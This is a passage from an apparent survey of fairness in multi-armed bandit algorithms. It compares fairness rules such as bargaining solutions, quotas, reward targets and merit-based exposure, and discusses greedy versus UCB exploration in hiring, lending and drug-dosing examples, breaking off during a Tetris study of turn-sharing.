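Baek and Farias divide the burden using a theorem about bargaining that John Nash published in 1950. Nash showed that maximising the product of the parties' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions: it wastes nothing, treats identical parties identically, doesn't depend on the units of measurement, and gives the same result when options that nobody would have chosen are removed. Here the parties are the groups, and each group's gain is the regret it avoids compared with learning alone.

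If group B makes a share s of the tries, group A gains 4s and group B gains 2.86 − 5.6s, both in multiples of ln T. The product of the two gains is largest when s is about 0.26. Total regret is then 10 per cent above the minimum in the long run, and it was 4.7 per cent higher in a simulation of 3,000 rounds.

Their algorithm, PF-UCB, recalculates these shares from its current estimates. When a patient arrives, it looks for an arm that currently has the highest index for some group and that the patient's own group has tried less than its share requires. If there is one, the patient gets it, and otherwise the patient gets the arm with the best average so far.

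The loss can grow with the number of groups. If every group stands to gain a similar amount, the bargaining solution keeps at least a fraction of order 1/√G of the total saving, where G is the number of groups. In randomly generated problems, though, the median loss fell from 7 per cent of the saving with three groups to 1.5 per cent with fifty. In a deliberately lopsided design, it rose from 33 per cent with three groups to 52 per cent with fifty.

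Baek and Farias also used records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between people. They fitted a model to the records, treated it as the truth and calculated the long-run regret of choosing among low, medium and high doses. The policy with the lowest total regret reduced regret by 23.7 ln T, 69.2 ln T and 7.6 ln T for three racial groups, labelled A, B and C. Under the bargaining solution, the reductions were 25.6 ln T, 49.4 ln T and 24.6 ln T. Group C's reduction more than tripled and the total fell by only 0.8 per cent, but group B's reduction fell by 29 per cent.

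Grouping the same patients by age had a smaller effect. Patients under 70 saved 15.4 instead of 13.1, older patients saved 48.7 instead of 54.9, and the total saving fell by 6 per cent.

One objection is that the policy with the lowest regret wrongs nobody, since group A in the two-group example does as well as it would have done alone. The fairness complaint is about how the groups divide a benefit, and Baek and Farias say that whether this matters depends on the application. They don't address unfairness unrelated to learning, such as group A's lack of access to the better drug 3.

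### One choice that serves many people

In a trial each patient gets a separate treatment, but sometimes a single choice applies to everyone, as when a company sets a policy for all its staff. Hossain, Micha and Shah, in *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, imagine ten people and two arms. Four people get a reward of 1 from the first arm and nothing from the second, and the other six get the reverse. Maximising the total reward means pulling the second arm every time, so the first four people never get anything.

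They let the algorithm choose probabilities and judge it by the product of everyone's expected rewards. If the first arm has probability x, the product is x⁴(1 − x)⁶, which is largest at x = 0.4. Each group's preferred arm is then chosen in proportion to the group's size. Their version of UCB has regret of order √T in this product, multiplied by factors that depend on the numbers of people and arms.

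That guarantee is weak because a product of many numbers below 1 is tiny. In the ten-person example the best possible product is 0.0012, so an algorithm that left someone with nothing in every round would lose only 0.0012 per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound rules out that failure only after about 56 million rounds. Later researchers have worked on faster algorithms and tighter bounds.

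Maximising the product also cannot guarantee particular people a set share of their best possible reward. In *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025) give the example of two people with opposite tastes, one entitled to a third of her best possible reward and the other to two thirds. Maximising the product gives each of them half, so the second person gets less than her share. The paper instead maximises total reward subject to guaranteeing each person a chosen fraction of their best possible reward. A policy that meets these guarantees always exists if the fractions add up to no more than 1. The proposed algorithm's regret in total reward is of order √T, and its shortfall on the guarantees is of order T^(3/4).

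In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) want people to have an equal say instead of equal or proportionate rewards. Each of N people controls 1/N of the probability of choosing an arm, and can give that share only to their favourite arm or arms. If two people prefer one arm and a third prefers another, the first arm gets a probability of 2/3. Equalising rewards would give it 1/2, and maximising the total would give it 1.

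Giving each person an equal voice leads to a different result from Hossain and colleagues' rule when one arm is a good compromise. Suppose two people each get 1 from their own favourite arm and nothing from the other's, and both get 0.9 from a third arm. Hossain and colleagues' rule maximises the product of their rewards, so it always pulls the third arm and both get 0.9. With an equal voice, the algorithm pulls each favourite half the time, and both average 0.5.

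Caiata and colleagues accept this kind of loss. They think a good second choice can't replace influence over the decision. They cite psychological research in which people cared about a fair hearing as well as the result. In one example, a woman left court angry even though the judge had dismissed her traffic ticket, because nobody had listened to her evidence. In Caiata and colleagues' own experiments, giving people equal voice reduced total reward and equality only slightly. But if both people would vote for the compromise, it is hard to see how excluding it for the sake of equal voice respects either of them.

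The learning algorithm has to find each person's favourite arm, so it learns more slowly when someone's favourite is nearly tied with another arm. At one natural setting, part of the bound on its mistakes grows like 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest gap between anyone's favourite and a less preferred arm. Shrinking that gap from 0.2 to 0.02 makes this part 10,000 times larger.

### Equal error rates and similar treatment

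A group can also suffer because of when its members arrive. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) studies an algorithm that chooses among prediction rules under full information, with outcomes that may follow any pattern. The paper assumes every rule is equally accurate for both groups, so any unfairness must come from how the algorithm combines them.

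Running a separate copy of Hedge for each group keeps the groups' error rates nearly equal. Each copy ends up close to the error rate of the best rule for its group, and that rate is the same for both groups. This guarantee requires Hedge to do neither much better nor much worse than the best single rule. Algorithms that adapt faster to change can beat the best rule for one group and not for the other, so they don't have this guarantee. A single copy of Hedge for everybody can't guarantee equal error rates either.

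Learning separately for each group can increase total regret under bandit feedback. In Baek and Farias's example, total regret is more than 50% higher when each group learns alone than under the bargaining solution. Blum and colleagues avoid this loss because their setting has full information, which makes exploration unnecessary.

They also proved that a stricter standard, equal rates of each kind of error across groups, cannot be guaranteed. Wrongly rejecting good applicants is one such kind of error. In their counterexample, half of group A's applicants are good throughout the run, while group B's are all bad in the first half and all good in the second. One of the two rules rejects everybody, and the other is wrong slightly more than a quarter of the time.

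In the first half, rejecting everybody is slightly the better rule, so a no-regret algorithm that ignores group membership follows it and rejects nearly all of the good applicants from group A who apply then. It switches rules in the second half, before any of group B's good applicants arrive. Overall, it rejects about 5/8 of the good applicants in group A and 1/4 of those in group B. Algorithms that use group membership fail on a similar construction too.

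Group averages can still hide arbitrary treatment of individuals. A lender that maximises reward may approve one applicant and reject another with almost the same finances because they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) requires the probability of approval to change gradually:

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L · (distance between x and y)

Here x and y describe any two possible applicants, and a smaller L makes the rule stricter. Joseph and colleagues' rule compares only people who arrive in the same round, while this one compares everyone who could ever apply.

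Suppose each applicant has a score between 0 and 1, all scores are equally common, and approving someone with score x earns the lender x − 0.5. Without the rule, the best policy approves everyone above 0.5. Under the rule with L = 5, the best policy raises the approval probability steadily from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.6. Applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 then have chances of 45 and 55 per cent instead of 0 and 100. The lender loses an average of 1/600 of a unit of reward per applicant for as long as it follows the rule.

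The rule also makes learning slower, even when measured against the best policy that obeys it. A lender that assumes linear rewards would otherwise only have to learn where the cutoff lies, but under the rule it must also learn how to shape the gradual change at each point along the cutoff, which depends on how many people lie on each side there. With d features, the cutoff is a surface of d − 1 dimensions, so the lender has more to learn as d grows.

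Up to logarithms, the regret is of order √T with up to three features and T^((d−2)/(d−1)) with d ≥ 4 features. No algorithm can improve on this rate when the rule measures distance by adding up the differences in each feature. For a million applicants, ignoring constants, the regret is 1,000 with three features, 10,000 with four and about 215,000 with ten. A lender can reduce the regret by comparing applicants on fewer features, but then it has to treat applicants alike if they differ only in the features it left out.

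## How much reward each fairness rule gives up

Most of these rules come with a regret bound, but bounds of the same size can describe very different losses because they use different benchmarks. Joseph et al., Zhang and Wang, and Sarkar et al. compare their algorithms with always choosing the best arm. Sinha, Wang et al., and *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* compare theirs with the best policy that obeys their own fairness rule. An algorithm can do very well by the second measure while earning less than half of what the best arm would.

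### Two benchmarks

The two measures differ by a fixed amount per round:

best-arm regret = fair-benchmark regret + T · (μ* − μ_fair)

Here μ_fair is the average reward per round of the best policy that obeys the rule. Fair-benchmark regret is mostly the reward lost while learning. The last term is the reward lost by obeying the rule, which would remain even if the algorithm were given every arm's mean at the start.

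In Sinha's five-arm simulation, the arms have mean rewards of 0.335, 0.203, 0.241, 0.781 and 0.617, and the reward targets are 0.167 per round for arm 1 and 0.067 for arm 2. The best policy that meets both targets earns 0.368 per round, while the fourth arm alone would earn 0.781. Over two million rounds, the difference is about 826,000 units of reward. With full information, BanditQ ended with a fair-benchmark regret of about −15,000, so its best-arm regret was about 811,000. Sinha plots only the fair-benchmark regret.

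An algorithm can get negative regret by ignoring the rule. Choosing among the five arms at random earns 0.435 per round, more than the fair benchmark, so its fair-benchmark regret would be about −135,000, nine times as far below zero as BanditQ's. But arm 1 would earn 0.067 per round instead of 0.167, and arm 2 would earn 0.041 instead of 0.067. Patil and colleagues note that an algorithm that breaks its quotas can have negative regret, and don't count it as a solution. Wang and colleagues likewise note that an unfair policy can earn more than the fair one under merit-based exposure. Fair-benchmark regret therefore means little without a measure of how far the algorithm fell short of the rule.

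The phrases "cost of fairness" and "price of fairness" refer to different losses in different papers. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, the cost of fairness is the permanent loss per round. Patil and colleagues use the same phrase for the best-arm regret of a fair algorithm, which includes the loss from learning. Zhang and Wang use "price of fairness" for the extra factor of log T in regret, and Sarkar and colleagues use it for the extra factor that depends on the number of arms.

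### The same five arms under every rule

The next table applies each rule to Sinha's five arms. The figures are calculated from the published means and assume that the algorithm has finished learning. The row for calibrated fairness, Liu and colleagues' rule, also assumes that each reward is 0 or 1.

| Rule | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 | Reward per round | Loss against best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
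| Best arm only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.781 | 0 |
| Exposure proportional to e^(4μ) | 9% | 5% | 6% | 53% | 27% | 0.634 | 0.147 |
| At least 10% of pulls each | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 0.608 | 0.173 |
| Calibrated fairness | 14% | 8% | 10% | 39% | 28% | 0.570 | 0.211 |
| Exposure proportional to the mean | 15% | 9% | 11% | 36% | 28% | 0.552 | 0.229 |
| Random play | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.435 | 0.346 |
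| BanditQ's reward targets | 50% | 33% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0.368 | 0.413 |

The rule that an algorithm must never favour a worse arm and the p-mean objectives both allow the first row in the long run.

BanditQ's targets lose more than random play because they send five rounds in six to two weak arms. Arm 2 needs about 4.9 rounds to earn one unit of reward, and the best arm would earn 3.85 units in that time. In general, guaranteeing λ per round to an arm with mean μ gives up

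λ · (μ*/μ − 1)

per round. Each unit guaranteed to arm 1 therefore reduces the total by 1.33 units, and each unit guaranteed to arm 2 reduces it by 2.85.

Equal quotas and exposure that rises with the mean both give better arms at least as many rounds as worse ones, so neither can do worse than random play. Reward targets can do worse, because they can give worse arms more rounds than better ones. If all five arms had to earn the same, the highest possible total would be 0.334 per round.

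The order of the rows depends heavily on the numbers chosen for each rule. Sinha says he set the means and targets arbitrarily. Targets a fifth as large would lose a fifth as much reward, about 0.083 per round. Quotas of 5 per cent would lose 0.086. Exposure proportional to e^(10μ) would lose only 0.034, but arms 1, 2 and 3 would together get 1.6 per cent of the pulls.

### Losses that end and losses that continue

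Quotas, reward targets and merit-based exposure all lose reward whenever they send pulls to an arm that is worse than the best. The loss per round doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so best-arm regret grows in proportion to T. Over two million rounds, quotas of 10 per cent would lose about 346,000 units of reward on the five arms.

Patil and colleagues tested whether a looser guarantee could avoid this permanent loss. They used ten arms, with a best mean of 0.8, the others lower by 0.02 to 0.10, and quotas of 5 per cent. Best-arm regret fell as they raised the tolerance, and above a threshold it grew only logarithmically again. For a million rounds, the condition in their theorem puts that threshold at about 39,000 pulls, which would leave each arm guaranteed only about 11,000 of its quota of 50,000.

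Joseph and colleagues' rule gives up reward only during learning. On the five arms, with a 5 per cent chance of error and observed averages equal to the true means, their algorithm FairBandits would drop the three weakest arms after about 2,500 rounds and arm 5 after about 4,600. It would lose about 1,040 units by then and nothing afterwards. UCB1 would lose about 340 units over two million rounds.

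Over a short run, a temporary loss can still add up to more than a permanent one. For its first 2,500 rounds, FairBandits plays at random and loses 0.346 per round, twice as much as the 10 per cent quotas. Its total loss falls below theirs only after about 6,000 rounds, if we ignore what the quota algorithm loses while learning. With more arms the wait can be far longer, because the random phase can last for order K³ rounds. A shop that replaces its products every few months might never finish the random phase.

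The p-mean objectives also compare an algorithm with the best arm, and the loss per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. Suppose an algorithm plays the five arms at random for the first 10,000 of two million rounds and the best arm after that. It loses 3,456 units in total, or 0.0017 per round. Its Nash regret is 0.0023, and its regret at p = −4 is 0.0089.

The reward lost is the same in all three cases. When p is below 1, p-mean regret is at least as large as ordinary regret per round, so a bound on it also bounds the reward lost per round. A bound on fair-benchmark regret does not guarantee this.

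### Near-equals are cheap to treat alike

Sharing pulls between arms that are almost equally good loses little reward. With means of 0.50 and 0.49, an even split loses 0.005 per round, or 1 per cent of the achievable reward. Over 10,000 rounds it loses 50 units, while UCB1 without any fairness rule would lose about 42. Over a million rounds, the even split loses 5,000 and UCB1 about 1,100.

The second-best of Sinha's arms is arm 5, with a mean of 0.617. A 10 per cent quota for arm 5 alone would reduce reward by 0.016 per round, or 2 per cent of the best arm's reward. Most of the 0.173 lost under equal quotas comes from the three weak arms.

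The rules' losses change differently as the gap between the arms widens. The next table gives the loss per round for a choice between one weaker arm and a best arm whose mean is 0.80.

| Weaker arm's mean | 20% quota | Target of 0.1 per round | Exposure proportional to e^(4μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.300 | 0.050 |

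Under a quota, the loss grows in proportion to the gap. Under a reward target it grows faster, because a weaker arm loses more per pull and needs more pulls to reach the target. Under the merit rule the loss rises until the gap is about 0.32 and then falls, because the weaker arm's share shrinks faster than the gap grows. With two arms and merit e^(cμ), the loss never exceeds about 0.28/c per round, whatever the gap. An operator can therefore limit the loss by choosing c, even without knowing the arms in advance.

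Requiring similar applicants to have similar chances also permanently reduces reward, but the loss is small. If L limits how fast the approval probability may change, a lender has to randomise only among applicants within about 1/L of the cutoff, where approving rather than rejecting changes the reward by at most order 1/L. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* proves that the average loss per applicant is of order 1/L², once L is large enough for the approval probability to rise from 0 to 1 within the range of possible applicants.

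In the earlier lending example, the loss per applicant is 1/(24L²) for any L of at least 1, which is 1/600 at L = 5 and 1/150 at L = 2.5. At L = 1 it is 1/24, a third of the 1/8 the lender would earn without the rule. At L = 0 every applicant has the same chance and the lender earns nothing on average. With a million applicants and L = 5, the permanent loss is about 1,700 units, compared with a learning loss of order 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

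### Which loss should count

An operator who cares about efficiency has good reason to measure every loss against the best arm. With Sinha's targets, a platform would give up 53 per cent of its achievable revenue, and this loss would not show up in a report of negative regret. The fair benchmark also gets easier to match as the rule gets stricter. If each of the five arms must get 20 per cent of the pulls, the only policy allowed is an even split, and an algorithm that learns nothing has zero regret against this benchmark.

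A defender of the targets can reply that the missing 826,000 units could be earned only by giving arms 1 and 2 nothing, and that nobody was entitled to earn them that way. By Sinha's analogy with a minimum wage, a firm that pays its staff the legal minimum doesn't count the money it could have saved by paying less as a loss.

Patil and colleagues also object that best-arm regret can't properly measure an algorithm that must meet quotas. Suppose an algorithm with 10 per cent quotas needlessly loses an extra 0.001 per round on the five arms. After two million rounds, this adds up to 2,000 units, which is hard to notice beside the 346,000 lost because of the quotas. Fair-benchmark regret separates the two losses, so it would reveal the avoidable one.

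The choice of benchmark should depend on whether the rule is still open to debate. Someone deciding between quotas of 5 and 10 per cent needs to know the loss against the best arm. Each quota has its own fair benchmark, and a perfect algorithm would have zero regret under both, so that regret can't show which quota gives up more reward. Once a law or contract has fixed the quota, the fair benchmark is better for choosing an algorithm. Under Joseph and colleagues' rule the two benchmarks are the same, since always playing the best arm obeys it.

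Both benchmarks use the measured rewards without correcting for bias. If arm 5 is a worker and clients' prejudice has lowered her mean reward from 0.717 to 0.617, then 0.027 of the 0.147 reward lost per round under exposure proportional to e^(4μ) comes from that prejudice. The platform loses this revenue even though her work is no worse.

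## Whether exploration helps or harms little-known arms

A platform that learns that Ben is slightly worse than Ana gradually stops giving him work. Critics who say that no-regret algorithms starve weaker arms have workers like Ben in mind, while defenders are thinking of new workers, about whom the platform knows almost nothing. The defenders compare UCB with the usual alternative, a greedy rule such as follow-the-leader, which always picks whoever looks best on past data. They argue that UCB's margin of error gives unfamiliar arms chances that a greedy rule would deny them.

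### How a greedy rule drops a good worker

Suppose clients have accepted 60 per cent of Cleo's work over 5,000 tasks. A new worker, Fay, joins, and clients would accept 80 per cent of her work in the long run. Fay gets one task, and then a greedy rule assigns the rest. If the client rejects her first task, she never gets another, just as a single failure could exclude Ana. A success followed by a failure also excludes Fay, because her average is then 0.5. With Cleo's average fixed at 0.60, Fay is permanently excluded in about 43 per cent of runs.

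UCB1 treats one success in two tasks as weak evidence. Fay's margin of error is 2.9, which gives her an index of 3.4. Cleo's is 0.66, so Fay gets the next task. Cleo's index would overtake Fay's only if Fay's average were 0.5 after nearly 700 tasks, which practically never happens to someone with a true success rate of 80 per cent. Even then, UCB1 would eventually return to Fay, as it does to every arm.

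*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) studies a milder remedy, a greedy rule with averages adjusted so that it takes more evidence to abandon an arm. For example, if the platform started Fay's record with three imaginary successes, her chance of permanent exclusion would fall from 43 to about 5 per cent. Over a long run a greedy rule still loses more than any no-regret algorithm, but over a short run it may lose less than UCB.

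### Why neglected arms look worse than they are

Whenever the greedy rule drops Fay, her recorded average is below 0.60, so anyone who checks the data will think the decision was right. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this error is systematic. If an algorithm's choices depend on past results, each arm's observed average reward is lower than its true mean, on average over many runs.

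This happens because an arm with lucky early results gets more pulls, which bring its average back down towards the truth, while an arm with unlucky early results gets fewer pulls, so its average stays low. The proof requires that a higher average never makes an arm less likely to be chosen, and that the results of an arm that isn't chosen don't affect the choice among the others. The greedy rule, Thompson sampling and a version of UCB meet these conditions.

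Three tasks are enough to produce the bias. Suppose Ana and Cleo each get one task, and the third goes to whoever has the higher average, or to Ana if they tie. Ana's expected average is then 0.752 instead of 0.80, and Cleo's is 0.576 instead of 0.60. Ana, the better worker, has the larger bias in this case.

Nie and colleagues also simulated two arms with means of 1.0 and 0.75 and a noise level of 1. After 16 rounds the bias was −0.32 under the greedy rule and −0.29 under UCB, so UCB's exploration had removed little of it. After 1,000 rounds the greedy rule's bias was still −0.20. In a simulation with three arms, the best arm's bias under UCB soon disappeared, but the weaker arms' averages could stay too low.

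One correction draws two results each time the algorithm chooses an arm and uses only the second to estimate the mean. This removes the bias but wastes half the data. A statistical method that accounts for how the algorithm chose arms removed over 80 per cent of the bias in short runs, but it requires the operator to add random noise to those choices. Neither method can correct the bias in data already collected. The bias matters for rules that set exposure by merit, since they usually estimate merit from these averages.

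### A hiring market that stops learning

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, show how greedy choices can exclude a whole group even though no employer is prejudiced. In their model, firms hire one after another, each taking one worker, and share data on how past hires turned out. Each firm sees every candidate's characteristics, predicts the candidate's skill and hires whoever has the highest prediction. Firms estimate a separate formula for each group in case the same characteristics predict skill differently across groups, although the true formulas are identical.

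If early minority hires happen to do badly, firms underrate the minority, hire fewer minority workers and so get less data to correct the error. When one candidate from each group applies to every firm, the error corrects itself, because the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that a firm hires the underrated one. The total loss then grows only like √N for N firms, up to logarithmic factors.

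This no longer works when the minority is outnumbered. With one minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates per job (ten are enough for 1,000 firms), there is nearly always a good majority candidate. The probability that no firm ever hires from the minority again shrinks no faster than a power of 1/ln N, so the expected loss grows almost in proportion to N. In simulations of 1,000 hires, permanent exclusion was rare with two candidates from each group and became more common as the number of majority candidates rose to 10, 30 and 100.

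One solution is to pay firms a subsidy equal to the difference between a candidate's UCB index and estimated skill, so that they hire as UCB would. The loss then grows like √N whatever the balance of the groups, and so does the total subsidy. Komiyama and Noda's hybrid scheme stops the subsidy once the margin of error is small enough. By then firms know enough about the minority for ordinary variation among candidates to keep them learning. The loss still grows like √N, but the total subsidy grows only like a power of ln N.

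They also analyse the Rooney Rule, named after an American football rule that requires teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. In the model, each firm must interview two finalists, one from each group. If interviews reveal enough new information, firms sometimes hire minority finalists and the exclusion ends.

However, the rule also keeps out strong majority candidates. With ten majority and two minority candidates of equal average ability, the best two both come from the majority 68 per cent of the time, and the rule then removes one of them. This continues even after firms have learned to judge both groups correctly. In a simulation, total losses were higher with the rule than with no intervention, but applying it for 100 rounds and then dropping it gave lower losses and fairer hiring.

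The case for temporary help relies on the assumption that the groups are identical, under which any lasting difference in hiring is a mistake. Komiyama and Noda acknowledge that fairness and efficiency would often conflict if the groups really differed.

### One firm's applicants

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared the two kinds of rule on 88,666 real applications to a large American company, made between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as data analysis. The company's recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of applicants on their résumés alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

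The researchers trained two models on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then had each choose 2,275 of the 39,947 later applicants, the same number the recruiters had interviewed. The greedy model picked the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The UCB model added a bonus for applicants whose education, work history or demographic details were unusual in the data. Both models updated after every 100 applicants, but the greedy one never chose anyone in order to learn.

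| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Greedy model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| UCB model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants. The greedy model gave them less than half the share of interviews that the recruiters did, while the UCB model gave them more than twice the recruiters' share, although it had no diversity goal. Exploration lowered the estimated hiring rate by five percentage points, or roughly 110 hires, but by the end of the period the two models' estimated rates were almost the same.

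When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB model's data, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters'. They also tried the greedy model with a quota that made each group's share of interviews match its share of applicants. Only about 10 per cent of the applicants it chose would have been hired. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, even if the batch had several strong ones or none.

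Whether UCB helps a little-known group depends on how well that group turns out to perform. In a simulation where Black applicants' success rate rose during 2018 until all of them would have been hired, the UCB model detected the change much sooner than the greedy model. When the researchers instead lowered a minority group's success rate, UCB chose far fewer of its members. A quota or an earnings target would have continued to protect that group.

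### What past hiring records can show

The company's records show who applied, so the shares of each group are exact. But they include hiring outcomes only for applicants whom a recruiter interviewed. Li, Raymond and Bergman used three methods to deal with the missing outcomes.

The first comparison used only people who were interviewed. The researchers built a model of the recruiters' preferences and compared the half of these people it ranked highest with the half the greedy model ranked highest. Of those only in the greedy model's top half, 17 per cent were hired, against 7 per cent of those only in the recruiter model's top half. This comparison can't show how well recruiters screen out bad applicants, because the people they screen out are never interviewed.

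The second method, which produced the estimates in the table, inferred how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done from the results of similar applicants who were. This works only if the data include all the useful information the recruiters had. That is plausible here, because the recruiters never met the applicants and the company's software reduced applications to a standard set of fields.

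The third method relies on weaker assumptions about the data, because the company assigned applicants at random to recruiters, some much more lenient than others. The researchers looked at people who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. Among them, 8.5 per cent of those with high UCB scores were hired, against 6.3 per cent of those with low scores. The difference is in the same direction as in the other tests, but it is smaller than its statistical error, so it can't confirm that UCB would nearly triple the hiring rate.

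The models also could learn only from applicants whom both they and the recruiters had chosen. A live trial would give stronger evidence, but Li, Raymond and Bergman found no report of any firm using a bandit algorithm to screen applicants.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied a much larger dataset of 4 million applications, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants, and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants, went to positions where the results were adverse to their group by American legal standards. Of people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce. The study doesn't test whether exploration would help, but if employers follow such recommendations, they never see how the people rejected everywhere would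 have performed.

### When exploration falls on a minority

Exploration can also harm the people it is tried on. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary navigation system that learns how fast two bridges are. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. In the minority, one driver in twenty can take either bridge and the rest can reach only the bottom one.

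When the system serves everyone, it has far more data about the top bridge. UCB's margin is therefore wider for the bottom bridge, and it tends to send drivers there if they have a choice. If the system served only the minority, it would have more data about the bottom bridge and would tend to send those drivers over the top one. The majority's presence therefore harms the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps it if the bottom one is.

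When the top bridge is faster, the minority's regret under LinUCB, a version of UCB for linear rewards, grows like √T with the majority present and stays constant without it. When the bottom bridge is faster, the two results swap. Raghavan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always come close to the lower of these two regrets.

This example shows that extra data can make a minority worse off, but the harm is tiny because the bridges' rewards differ by only 1/√T. With a million drivers, the difference is 0.001 and about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so the whole minority can lose at most about 2.5 units of reward. Baek and Farias's drug example, where one group bears all the regret, is a stronger reason to worry about who does the exploring.

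A greedy rule doesn't impose this burden, since it never gives anyone an option that looks worse for the sake of later users. Raghavan and colleagues proved that if the features of the options vary a little at random from one user to the next, a greedy rule that updates in batches nearly matches the best possible regret, both for the minority and for everyone together.

This seems to contradict Komiyama and Noda, who found that variation among candidates didn't protect an outnumbered minority, but the two papers use different models. In the bridge paper, one formula predicts rewards for everybody, so data about the majority also help the minority. In Komiyama and Noda's hiring model, firms estimate a separate formula for each group, so they learn nothing about minority candidates from majority hires.

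Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found exactly when a greedy rule succeeds in the long run, given a known, finite set of possible reward patterns. In those cases, almost any reasonable algorithm succeeds too, so greedy rules are safe mainly on easy problems.

A platform may not notice the danger if it tests a greedy rule alongside an exploring one. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) shows that when the two share data, the greedy rule's regret can stay constant because it benefits from the other algorithm's exploration. The greedy rule would look good in the test, but it could still drop Fay after one bad task if the platform used it alone.

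### When prejudice distorts the rewards

More exploration helps Fay because the platform's estimate of her is uncertain and more results bring it closer to the truth. It doesn't help a worker whose results are distorted. Suppose clients would accept 80 per cent of a worker's tasks if they judged them fairly, but prejudice lowers the figure to 70. In a run of a million rounds, UCB's confidence interval for her after 10,000 tasks is about 0.65 to 0.75, which excludes the fair rate of 0.80.

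No algorithm could do better from these rewards alone, because a worker who really deserved 70 per cent would produce the same data. Zhang and Wang's remedy for manipulated ratings doesn't solve this, because its extra regret would grow in proportion to T if prejudice affected every task.

The hiring study has the same weakness. Its models predict whether managers would hire an applicant, and managers may be prejudiced. Li, Raymond and Bergman therefore claim only that the models are better at choosing applicants who meet the company's own criteria. They could say little about later performance, because the company had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data. Some screening systems are trained to predict recruiters' decisions instead, which copies the recruiters' prejudices more directly.

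Correcting the distortion requires information from outside the rewards. Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, supply it by assuming that the groups' true average rewards are equal. In their model, the recorded reward of an arm in the disadvantaged group is

true reward + group bias + random noise

Both the true reward and the bias depend on the features of each case. The algorithm estimates each arm's recorded reward and each group's average. For an arm in the disadvantaged group, it subtracts that group's average from the arm's estimate and adds the other group's average. It then adds margins of error and pulls the arm with the highest result. In round t, it also chooses at random with probability 1/t^(1/3). Its regret on the true rewards is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

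Suppose Ana and Ben belong to one group, with recorded rates of 0.80 and 0.78, and Dev and Cleo to the other, with 0.70 and 0.60. The group averages are 0.79 and 0.65, so the algorithm adds the difference of 0.14 to Dev's and Cleo's rates, raising them to 0.84 and 0.74, and eventually gives Dev most of the work. If prejudice caused the whole difference between the groups, this adjustment is correct. If there was no prejudice, the platform loses an average of 0.10 on each task it gives Dev instead of Ana, for as long as the algorithm runs, and Ana loses work to someone who does it less well. The platform can't tell from the recorded rewards which is true.

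In simulations with ten arms, half of them in the disadvantaged group, the algorithm gave that group about half the pulls. Its regret on the true rewards was about as low as an ordinary UCB algorithm's regret on the recorded ones. But the simulations generated both groups' true rewards in the same way, so the assumption held by design. Schumann and colleagues also used data on household incomes in the Philippines and criminal risk scores in the United States. Because nobody knows the true rewards in those data, they could show only that the correction gave up little recorded reward.

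A second, less biased measure would be better evidence than an assumption. Schumann and colleagues suggest that a lender could check an early signal such as a down payment against eventual repayment, and an employer could check interview scores against a year of job performance. Repayment and job performance are known only later, and only for people who got the loan or the job, so exploration still helps to collect them.

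Prejudice can also change as an organisation hires. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models a hiring process in which people prefer candidates like themselves, so earlier hires affect how later candidates are scored. It proves a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm and presents an algorithm that nearly matches it without knowing the size of the bias. This works because the model specifies how the bias depends on past hiring, and a real employer would have to establish that relationship separately.

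## Evidence from users, workers and platforms

Li, Raymond and Bergman ran their hiring models on old applications, so nobody experienced the models' decisions. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested a live bandit algorithm with a fairness rule on people and asked them what they thought of it.

### Sharing turns in a game of Tetris

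The researchers recruited 290 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the answers of 282. Players worked in pairs to get the highest joint score. In each of the game's 30 rounds, the algorithm gave one player control of seven falling blocks while the other watched. The two players were the arms, and the reward was a player's average score per turn, scaled by a fixed maximum. Depending on the pair, the algorithm guaranteed each player at least 25, 33 or 50 per cent of the turns.

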